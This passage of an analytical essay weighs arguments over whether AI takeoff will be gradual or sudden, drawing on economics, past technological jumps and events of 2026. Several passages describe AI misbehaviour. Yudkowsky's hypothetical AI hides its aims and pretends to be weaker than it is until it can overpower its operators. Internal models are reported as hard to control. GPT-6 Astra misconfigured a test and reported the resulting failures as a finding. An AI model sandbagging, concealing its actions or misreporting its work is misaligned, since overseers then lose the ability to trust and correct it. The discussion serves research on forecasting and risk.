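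Hanson saw nothing new in recursion. Tools have always helped to make other tools, and occasionally a set of them improves together very quickly. Such bursts usually end soon, and by his count at most three in human history substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

### What ape and human brains suggest

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to make the dispute more exact by asking how much extra thinking ability a mind gains when it uses its thinking to make better minds. He introduced the question with the example of a nuclear reactor. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked uranium and graphite until each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of neutrons emerge after a delay, and without those each neutron would have led to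 only 0.9946 new ones. If the immediate neutrons alone had multiplied by 1.0006, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

A change of 0.6% in one number makes the reaction about 1,200 times faster. Fermi knew about the delay and pulled out the control rod in small steps. Someone who kept adding bricks out of curiosity would have seen no warning in the earlier readings. Yudkowsky used the reactor only as a simple example of gradual changes having a sudden effect, not as evidence about AI. He took his evidence from the evolution of the brain.

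A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet humans build spacecraft while chimpanzees crack nuts with stones. If a modest difference in brains can produce such a large difference in ability, a modest improvement in an AI might also make it far more capable.

Yudkowsky also inferred from the fossil record that the returns on improving a brain had not been falling steeply. *Australopithecus*, an ape that walked upright, appeared about four million years ago, *Homo erectus* about two million years ago and our own species about 300,000 years ago. The step from *Homo erectus* to us took no longer than the step before it, but it should have taken perhaps ten times as long if better brains had become exponentially harder to find. He thought this meant that an AI able to redesign itself might grow much faster than human societies, which never had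 that option. He warned that this short version of the argument was heavily simplified, though a longer analysis led him to roughly the same conclusion.

However, equal time is a poor measure of equal effort. If intelligence became more useful to our ancestors as they lived in larger groups and made better tools, natural selection may have favored it more strongly in the later period. The steady pace would then hide the fact that further gains were becoming harder. Paul Christiano also argues that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science or build machines, so that ability could lie unused for a long time and then appear suddenly. AI developers, by contrast, constantly test for useful abilities and would notice them much earlier.

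AI's record is also evidence against a simple reading of the size comparison between chimpanzee and human brains. Effective compute has grown at least twelvefold a year, which means it grows by the ratio of human to chimpanzee brain size about every six months. None of these increases has produced anything like the difference between chimpanzees and people, though one that crossed the right threshold still might.

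**Language and culture.** A common reply to Yudkowsky is that the human advantage came mostly from what people learn from one another. People had brains of about the modern size 300,000 years ago but began farming only about 12,000 years ago, so brains alone evidently did not produce technology. A modern engineer raised without language or inherited knowledge would probably not invent even the bow. Language let people pass on their discoveries, so each generation started with more knowledge, and larger populations added to it faster.

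If culture explains the jump from ape to human, AI cannot repeat that jump, because AI companies already train their models on the written record of human culture. But this doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have not learned to talk or do arithmetic as children do, so some change in the brain had to come first. Culture accumulated very little until that change and kept growing afterwards, so a small change may have made a very large gain possible.

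### A last missing skill

Suppose a job takes ten skills and fails if any one of them does. A machine that succeeds 95% of the time at nine of them but only 5% at the tenth completes about 3% of jobs. If the tenth skill also reaches 95%, it completes 60%. The change is sudden only if the tenth skill improves quickly, but that improvement has a much larger effect because the machine is already good at the other nine.

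*ARC-AGI-3*, a test made of simple video games, provided an example in July 2026. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the aim and then win. The score depends on how few moves the player needs compared with people. OpenAI was puzzled that its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. The company found that the official test setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long.

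OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarise old moves instead of losing them. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), this raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% without retraining, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The ability to remember thus raised the test score more than many months of ordinary improvement might have. Yet OpenAI's products already had both settings, so the score jumped without any change in what customers could use. A real-world jump would require a missing skill that nobody has supplied, despite the profit in doing so. Lasting memory might be such a skill. A machine that learned something from every job and passed it on to millions of copies would accumulate knowledge much faster than any human culture has.

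### Hardware waiting for better software

Spare hardware can make a breakthrough's effect larger. If the missing idea comes late, the world will already have chips that can use it at once. Yudkowsky's fast scenario depends on this existing hardware. In it, the first AI that can profitably improve itself rewrites its own software, or buys or steals access to vastly more computers, so it needs no new factories at the start.

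Some of the spare hardware is left over from training. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token (a word or part of one) for each adjustable number in the network, and reading or writing a token with the finished model takes about two. If a data centre trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in three months, the same chips could process about 90 trillion in the next three. A person who talked for eight hours every working day would produce about six million tokens in that time, so the data centre could match the output of roughly 14 million such people. Writing text uses chips less efficiently than training does, and reasoning models write a great deal that nobody reads, so the useful number might be ten or more times smaller, though that would still be a very large workforce to gain in a day.

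A new model causes a sudden jump only if it can do something important that the last one couldn't, since copies of the last one were already working on similar hardware. Extra copies also add little where research has to wait for experiments.

The amount of hardware available depends on when the discovery is made. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the world's stock in 2023 could have supported at most 100 million human-equivalent workers. If that stock has since grown 3.3-fold a year, as AI computing capacity has, the limit is now about 3.6 billion. That is close to the number of people in the world's labour force, so a discovery made today could in principle double the world's workforce.

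Hardly any of this hardware is idle, though. When OpenAI restricted experiments on its Astra models in August, other work took up most of the freed chips within a week. To use these computers, the new AI would have to persuade or pay their owners, or steal access. Owners would probably rent to the highest bidder, so the hardware could be reallocated within weeks, but this would also alert everybody else that something had happened.

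### Jumps in past technologies

How often a technology suddenly leaps ahead is partly a matter of record. The research group AI Impacts searched for cases, as AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, explains. For each new record, the researchers calculated how early it arrived:

$$\text{jump in years} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{past progress per year}} - \text{years since the last value}.$$

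If a measure had been rising by two units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five, a jump of 95 years. The same method works for exponential trends, using percentage growth. The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point was well outside it.

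A team led by Grace (2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 fields and found ten events that produced large, robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of 1918, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

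About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of one in any year, and these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers sought out trends that seemed likely to have jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey of 50 technologies, found 12 with big jumps, of which perhaps four, or 8% of the total, would meet AI Impacts' standard.

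The kind of measure made a large difference. The counts below include jumps from less certain trends:

| What the trend measured | Trends | Jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature of a product, such as a ship's size | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| A technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| How well a product does its main job | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Everything else | 8 | 5 | 4 |

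An AI that suddenly excels at one test may be no great advance at its main job, because builders can push one feature to an extreme by sacrificing others. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to destroy things.

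Only two of the ten events, nuclear weapons and the superconductor, followed closely on surprising new science. Several of the others depended on a technology reaching a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. The one that did so in 1919 crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace notes that people watching the speed of rockets could have foreseen the similar jump that missiles made in 1957. The arrival of a last missing skill in AI might be as predictable if someone tracked that skill separately.

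Jumps also tended to coincide with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. Reasoning models seem to fit this pattern. Language models had made slow progress for four years on *ARC-AGI-1*, a puzzle test, before OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called this a "step-function increase". A competition entry using another method had already scored 53.5% that year on a different set of the puzzles, so the step was smaller for AI as a whole than for language models.

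Neither of the study's only two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, jumped ahead by even ten years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts reviewed the arguments that human-level AI would be an exception and found them "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

But the study's thresholds are much too high for AI. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a ten-year jump would multiply it by about 60 billion. A two-year jump, which would multiply it by 144, would not have counted, although it could put one laboratory far ahead of the rest. The low historical rate is therefore good evidence against a leap worth a century of progress, but much weaker evidence against one worth a year or two.

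### Hacking and puzzle games in 2026

Two cases from 2026 looked like jumps at the time. In April, Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found it about seven months ahead of the trend at turning known software flaws into working attacks, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five). It was less clear that Mythos was much better at finding flaws, because companies were also spending far more on looking for them.

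Seven months is a real step, but far short of the ten years that AI Impacts required. Anthropic also had an intermediate version of the model, which scored close to GPT-5.5, so the change was more gradual inside the company than it looked from outside. Whether Mythos was a jump in general ability depends on which models it is compared with. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, reports one analysis in which Mythos breaks from the trend for Anthropic's own models but not from the trend for all laboratories, though another researcher doubted that this analysis meant much.

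Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, points out that straight lines on graphs don't rule out huge jumps in practical impact. An attack that almost works does no damage, so a modest improvement in skill may suddenly make many attacks possible.

On *ARC-AGI-3* the rise was much faster. These are scores on the standard setup:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Points won for each point missed |
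|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models | under 1% | under 0.01 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 0.004 |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 0.015 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 0.08 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 0.43 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.7 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 3.8 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 2.4 |

ARC Prize reported the May score in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the June score in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the July scores in *Results*, and the September score in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz reported the last two scores in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (both November 2026).

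The sharpest step came between 9 and 24 July. AI Impacts' formula can measure it, using progress since 1 June as the trend. In percentage points, Opus 5 made about 135 days of progress in 15, so it was four months early. But percentage points exaggerate a step up from the lowest scores, which have little room to be any lower. Opus 5 was three weeks early by the ratio in the last column, which grew more evenly. GPT-6 Astra was about three weeks early in percentage points and not early at all by the ratio. This looks like a very fast trend with one moderate jump.

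The scoring also makes progress look more sudden because it squares a player's efficiency. A model that takes ten times as many moves as the human standard gets 1% for a level, one that takes three times as many gets 11%, and one that matches the standard gets 100%. ARC Prize also observed that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. Progress on a single game is therefore abrupt, though averaging over dozens of games makes it smoother.

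Comparing scores from different setups makes the jump look much larger. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its private reasoning from move to move, but part of the gap between that score and July's 7.8% comes from the change of setup, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. Some of the ability may also have existed earlier. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that July's Opus 5 completed every level and scored 99.95% when run with the vendor's own software.

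Even so, the trend was fast enough to surprise François Chollet, who designed the test. He had guessed that a leading model would master it in about a year, and it took roughly half that. ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change", but stressed that the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of the real world. There was no comparable change in the economy between March and November.

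The same results bear on Hanson's argument that innovations spread. GPT-6 reached 99.95% on 2 September with the setup that lets models keep their reasoning. In ARC Prize's table, where most recent scores use that setup, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 97.5% by 13 October and Claude Fable 5.2 had 97.7% by 9 November. OpenAI's rivals came close within six to ten weeks, although the companies keep their methods largely secret. A lead of that length would be ample for an AI that could remake itself in 100 hours, but it is too short to build even one successor when training runs take about three months.

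## Whether weaker machines would reach the market first

Rivals who catch up within weeks are one protection against a sudden jump. Another could be customers who already use weaker machines before anyone can build the strong one. Paul Christiano made that case in a 2018 essay, and according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he took over from Hanson as the main defender of gradual takeoff. He agreed with Yudkowsky that AI would eventually improve itself at a runaway pace, but they disagreed about what the world would look like just before that.

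### Almost as good, and earlier

Christiano's argument has four steps:

1. A somewhat worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so someone can build it sooner.
2. The worse version is almost as useful.
3. Anything that useful is worth a fortune, so many people try to build it as soon as they can.
4. The worse version therefore arrives first, and it has already changed the economy by the time the better one exists.

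Christiano also argued that somebody would almost certainly build a weaker AI first because it would be so profitable. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI that would take over the world, half as much would have trained one that could only transform the world six months earlier. Its owner would have had six months of enormous profits. The same reasoning applies to the AI before that one, so Christiano expected the economy to speed up in stages. AI good enough to produce growth of, say, 50% a year would come some years before AI good enough for 100%.

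The argument depends mostly on the second step, because the first is true of almost any technology and the third mostly follows from the second if investors are paying attention. But usefulness doesn't always fall in proportion to quality. An engine with 5% less power sells for a little less, but an aeroplane with 5% too little lift can't take off.

Christiano expected AI to be like the engine because developers design for usefulness. If AI's value comes from general ability, they will accept slower, more expensive machines to get it early, so the first general machines will be weak. He thought history supported him, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

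### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Christiano also proposed a test. On his view, gross world product will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The two doublings imply annual growth of

$$2^{1/4} - 1 \approx 19\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 - 1 = 100\%.$$

He also expected an eight-year doubling (about 9% growth a year) before a two-year one (about 41%). The threshold for explosive growth, 30% a year, lies between his two main rates, so an economy could be growing explosively before its first one-year doubling.

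AI can improve smoothly and still fail this test. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI may contribute too little to show up in world output until it is close to transforming everything. A reply to it, evidently by Christiano, works through the simplest case, in which AI and people do the same work and their outputs just add up. Here AI output triples every year while human output stays at 100:

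| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output first doubles within a year in year 5. Over the previous four years it rises from 101 to 200, just short of double, and ordinary growth in human output would be enough to complete the doubling. If human output grows by 3% a year, the economy passes the test as long as AI output grows less than about 3.2-fold a year. If AI output grows fourfold a year, total output rises by only two thirds in the four years before the first one-year doubling, because AI is too small a part of the economy until the end of that period.

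Christiano thought AI output was then growing faster than threefold a year, but he expected several things to slow it down. People and AI working together produce more than they would separately, which makes AI visible in the figures earlier. Research also needs computers and large experiments, and investment can't keep rising at its recent pace. However, a large share of AI labour might go into AI research, where it would have to match only millions of people rather than billions. AI could then speed up its own development while its total output was still tiny compared with humanity's.

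Given all this, he raised his odds that the world would fail the test from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Nearly all of that was in cases where it would fail narrowly. He put the chance of a really abrupt jump below 10%, so he disagrees with Yudkowsky more than the 40–50% suggests.

He considered the size of AI revenue the biggest open question. If revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars before AI transformed the world, he thought the economy would very probably pass. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether the economy passed would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investment in AI. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of about \$131 billion. Even if that tripled every year, it would stay in the hundreds of billions for almost two years and take about four to reach \$10 trillion.

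The test is also hard for machines without bodies to meet. At a low elasticity of substitution, even unlimited free cognitive work would not double output, so the four-year doubling might not happen until cheap robots arrived, even if every office in the world adopted such a machine. If the machine then designed the robots very quickly, the takeoff would count as sudden under the test.

History is little guide here. Kokotajlo, working with AI Impacts, looked for past periods in which world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. The 300 years after 1300 come close, because output doubled then after failing to double in the previous 1,200 years. But it had doubled in the 1,200 years up to 1200, so the case doesn't strictly count. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so the later growth looks partly like a recovery.

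### Machines that almost work

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay almost line by line, and the two then argued for several days in an online chat. Yudkowsky granted that every invention has precursors. Fermi's reactor was nearly critical an hour before it became critical, and the Wright brothers built other aircraft before the one that worked. But he argued that those earlier aircraft did not fly 80% as well, and that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions.

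He expected at least two thresholds of this kind in AI. One is the point at which runaway self-improvement begins, and the other is concealment. An AI that wanted to act against its operators but could hide only 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to wait until it could hide everything. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI whose ability doubles every six months and that needs four times its present ability to win. Its best strategy is to pretend to be weaker than it is for a year, which looks to everyone else like a year of disappointing progress.

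Christiano replied that individual projects often find a missing piece and leap ahead, but that the leading projects in a well-funded field rarely do, because they have already found the easy gains. They argued most about Go. He estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 rating points a year and that DeepMind's best program ended up about 3,200 points above the best of 2012, which amounts to 16 years of progress in about five. After allowing for extra hardware and for ratings that overstated the program's strength, he thought it was perhaps ten years ahead of schedule.

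That is a large jump, and he had started the conversation with a lower figure. He said the jump happened because hardly anyone had spent money on Go before DeepMind did. If he is right, an industry that has already spent hundreds of billions of dollars cannot jump the way a small field can when a rich company enters it.

Yudkowsky answered that the money may be going to the wrong ideas. The Wright brothers' spending was a negligible share of all spending on transport. A trillion-dollar AI industry could likewise overlook the idea that matters, and someone could then put a billion dollars into it before anyone else had put in a hundred million. Christiano's third step therefore requires investors to recognize the right idea as well as want the profit.

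So far, the best-funded companies have mostly known which ideas to pursue. Since 2021 they have produced the leading systems, working along the same broad lines. This favours Christiano's view that weaker machines would reach the market first, although a neglected idea would not appear in this record until somebody found it.

His forecast of income was less accurate. The debate took place shortly after OpenAI showed Codex, an early AI for writing programs. Christiano guessed that it would soon earn under \$10 million a year and then double annually, which comes to at most about \$320 million by 2026. AI for programming would exceed that if it made up just over 0.25% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales. Yudkowsky made no forecast, but he said that if he had to bet on income jumping somewhere, he would choose a lightly regulated business like this one.

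### How slow adoption can make the economy jump

Yudkowsky also objected that even if AI improved smoothly, institutions would block most of what weaker machines could do for the economy. Scientists can already design a vaccine in about a day, and the rest of the wait is for testing and approval, so a machine that designs one in an hour would save almost no time. Laws that stop people from building houses would stop machines too. He expected economic output to grow at its usual rate until a machine appeared that didn't need anyone's permission.

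In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Carl Shulman, another participant, answered by going through the American economy sector by sector. He pointed out that manufacturing is worth trillions of dollars a year, that robotic factories are legal, and that a company can put a new factory wherever the government is friendly. Finance is worth over a trillion; restaurants, groceries and hotels about a trillion; and software close to half a trillion. Warehouses and driving add hundreds of billions each. He saw room in all these sectors for automation that regulators allow or even welcome. In medicine and law, a licensed person could pass on the machine's advice and serve many more clients.

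Yudkowsky thought this kind of reasoning was too optimistic. He said that in early 2020 it would have led people to predict that some country would let factories produce the new Covid vaccines well before American regulators approved them. Shulman replied that drugs are in the most heavily regulated tenth of the economy, and that past growth figures already reflect a normal amount of foolishness.

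Shulman's list makes it hard to believe that regulation alone could keep growth near 3%. It is weaker evidence about how fast the economy would change, because a firm with every permit it needs may still take years to rebuild its warehouses. That speed matters a great deal in his account because he expected an intelligence explosion less than a year after broadly human-level AI. Most of the economic change people could observe before the explosion would therefore have to come from machines weaker than human-level AI.

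In 1998 More had used the slowness of organisations to argue that a superhuman machine would change the world gradually. Yudkowsky used it to argue that the change would be sudden. They disagree about which machines this slowness would delay. If every machine needs customers, partners and permits, the delay stretches out the whole takeoff, but if only the weaker machines need them, the delay removes the early part of the economic change and leaves the end just as abrupt.

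Suppose firms take five years to make full use of a new AI, and AI takes three years, Davidson's median estimate, to go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive work to being able to do all of it. When AI that can do all of it appears, firms have only just finished adopting AI from two years before it could do a fifth, and world output has hardly risen. If the new AI also takes five years to spread, growth picks up over several years, much as More expected. If it can set up its own companies, or take what it needs without permission, most of the change arrives at once.

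Christiano answered that the delay would shrink gradually. Today's AI is slow to deploy and a very powerful one would be quick, so an AI in between should take an intermediate time. Shulman similarly argued that later machines can help manage their own introduction. This is plausible, since a capable machine could do much of the work of installing new software at a company. But the argument supports the four-year doubling only if the delay becomes short while the machines are still fairly weak.

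Slow adoption is therefore ambiguous evidence. It shows that the economy restrains current machines, but it also makes Christiano's test harder to pass, because it leaves more of the economic change to strong machines.

### Gradual change at high speed

A takeoff that passed the test could still be turbulent. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the side of Mount Everest, which rises smoothly from each millimetre to the next but is still very steep. In the tripling example above, growth goes from 2% to 100% in four years, though the first year looks ordinary. A government that became alarmed when growth reached 7% would have two years before it reached 50%, less time than many countries need to pass and enforce a major law.

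The same smooth progress can also seem slow at one point and shocking at another. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 changes everything, even though the two steps are the same size on a logarithmic graph.

When progress speeds up, a lead that stays the same in months can become a much larger lead in ability. With effective compute rising twelvefold a year, a laboratory six months ahead has about 3.5 times its rival's effective compute. If progress becomes twice as fast for both and the lead is still six months, the ratio is 12. At ten times the original pace, the ratio is about 250,000, and the rival would have to cut the gap to about two and a half weeks to bring it back to 3.5.

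How far ahead the leader stays depends partly on what it sells. If it offers its best AI to the public, rival researchers can study what the AI does and use it to speed up their own work, which helps them keep up. A company that keeps its best AI for its own staff is the only one to get the speed-up, so its lead in months may grow.

Christiano expected heavy investment to keep leads short. But in the 2021 exchange he conceded that he had recently lost a bet on this. He had expected competitors to narrow the lead of the chip designer Nvidia, and had moved money from its shares into other semiconductor companies, which gained 50% over the year while Nvidia gained 70%. A year of share prices is weak evidence. Yudkowsky gave a better example in the chip manufacturer TSMC, which held an advantage that competitors with billions to invest had not matched. Intel had held one before it.

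### Machines that companies keep to themselves

Christiano's argument also assumes that a company with a valuable machine will sell it. But on 7 April 2026 Anthropic declined to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, citing its large increase in capabilities. This was the model that was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. Willison (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Anthropic gave access to a restricted set of partners so that the software industry could prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system.

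*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card, its detailed account of a model's abilities and risks, without putting the model on sale. In Christiano's third step, a more useful machine reaches the market sooner because people will pay more for it. But Anthropic kept this model off the market because the skill that made it valuable to software companies also made it valuable to criminals.

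Anthropic had said from the start that it eventually wanted customers to be able to use models of this class "at scale" (quoted in WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview*). On 9 June, nine weeks after the restricted release, it put Claude Fable 5 on general sale. According to the unofficial site mythos.one, Fable 5 routes high-risk requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, while a version called Mythos 5 lifts those safeguards in some fields for trusted partners.

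Nine weeks makes little difference to a test based on a four-year doubling. The form of the release matters more, because ordinary customers got most of the new machine's abilities but not the riskiest ones. Its strongest skills could therefore reach the economy only through the partners Anthropic had chosen.

By November, Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than anything they had released, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions said that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, because the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to reserve future leading models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

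The size of the gap is uncertain because the sources are anonymous and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. Some public evidence supports its existence. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. Even so, Mills reports that the internal models still fall short of surpassing people in virtually every field.

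Yudkowsky predicted in 2021 that the most advanced prototypes would be well ahead of anything on sale, because turning a prototype into a product would take too long. The companies could now sell access to their internal models almost immediately, but they hold back because they are unsure whether they can control those models. Christiano had partly allowed for this. He expected the usefulness of AI to rise smoothly, but said that income might rise in steps whose size depended on when companies chose to release products.

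Weaker machines still come first, and companies still sell them, but it is now less safe to assume that the machines on sale are close to the best that exist. If a company holds back two years of progress and then releases it all at once, its researchers see no jump, but its customers get two years of progress in a day. If it never releases the model, world output may stay on trend while the model keeps speeding up research inside the company. Christiano's test would then not detect most of the takeoff until very late, even if the technology had developed smoothly.

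Keeping a model internal also leaves the feedback loop running. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said that the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself. Halting training would be different, because there would be no stronger machine to hold back, and so would banning the use of AI in AI research. Christiano said in 2021 that a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused for some time to let AI speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds. The companies are nowhere near refusing this help now, since their own agents do a large share of the work.

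AI companies still have a financial reason to release their models. Anthropic, for example, has to pay its enormous computing bills from sales or with investors' money. Mills describes a proposal that would let a company earn money from an internal model without opening it to the public, by building it into narrower products for business, science and mathematics.

Christiano's test could still be met if a company kept its best machine private but sold the medicines or factory designs it produced. World output could then rise a great deal before anyone outside the company had used the machine. Customers would learn what the medicines could do but not much about the machine, and competitors couldn't use it for their own research. The company's lead could therefore keep growing while the economy appeared to be going through a gradual takeoff.

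## How far AI has spread through the economy by late 2026

About a quarter of American businesses used AI in late 2026. That could mean economics was restraining very capable AI systems, or that the systems were less capable than their most famous results suggest. When companies keep their best systems to themselves, the rest of the economy can respond only to the ones on sale.

### Proofs and paid work

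On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) highlights one of them, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no fast program can approximate the answer even slightly better than a standard method does (strictly, that doing so is NP-hard). Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found that the paper was almost unreadable without AI help and that its proof relied on a "completely new bizarre code".

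Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day. Skilled forecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a famous list that includes the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year.

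These results are superhuman in the weak sense, but they are poor evidence of thinking that no group of people could match. Alpöge steered the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had written a 900-page draft proof without AI, which others are still checking. Three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result when they heard rumours of the Unique Games proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). An unreadable proof also need not be deep. Alpöge called his attempt at a version for human readers, which passed 250,000 pages, an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*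 (2026).

Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result people had named in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Williams thinks he may be right. But he also thinks this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so the same AI could struggle to plan a wedding.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a fairly direct check on that. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already finished, mostly for clients on freelance platforms, such as animations, floor plans, product designs, data analysis and video games. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and three people compare its work with the professional's. The AI gets no credit for a project unless most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equally good. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and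 cost \$200.

In October 2025 the best AI succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Some of the rise to 15.8% came from better equipment, as each AI in the mid-2026 tests had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI to criticise its drafts.

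A score of 41.3% does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work. The index leaves out physical work, projects that need conversation with the client or a team, and work whose results take time to judge. It covers 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, the platform that supplied most of the projects, and gives a one-hour job the same weight as a hundred-hour one.

The results also cast doubt on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI, which underlies METR's task lengths and Tadepalli's capability estimate. The Center for AI Safety found that AI was no less likely to succeed on the freelance projects that took professionals longer. AI couldn't playtest a game or write down a tune by ear, though both are quick for a person who knows how. The assumption may hold for programming, but it's an unreliable basis for forecasts about jobs in general.

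Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements an employee would have to meet, and that a manager would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...* on a later round that included both of those models, and again none of the six tested met the standard.

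Scores are higher where the work has clear right answers. The best model in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* scores 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but points out that this leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

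The AI that people could buy in late 2026 was far better than almost anyone at some things and worse than a competent freelancer at others, so it was not the weakly superhuman machine of the 1998 debate, which had every human ability and more speed. The contrast between its strengths and weaknesses is probably a little exaggerated, because unreleased models produced the famous proofs, while the work tests used models that anyone could rent.

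### What the surveys count

Three American or international surveys measure how many people and firms use AI, and they disagree because they ask about different things.

| Survey | Who answers | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | Businesses | About 25% use AI |
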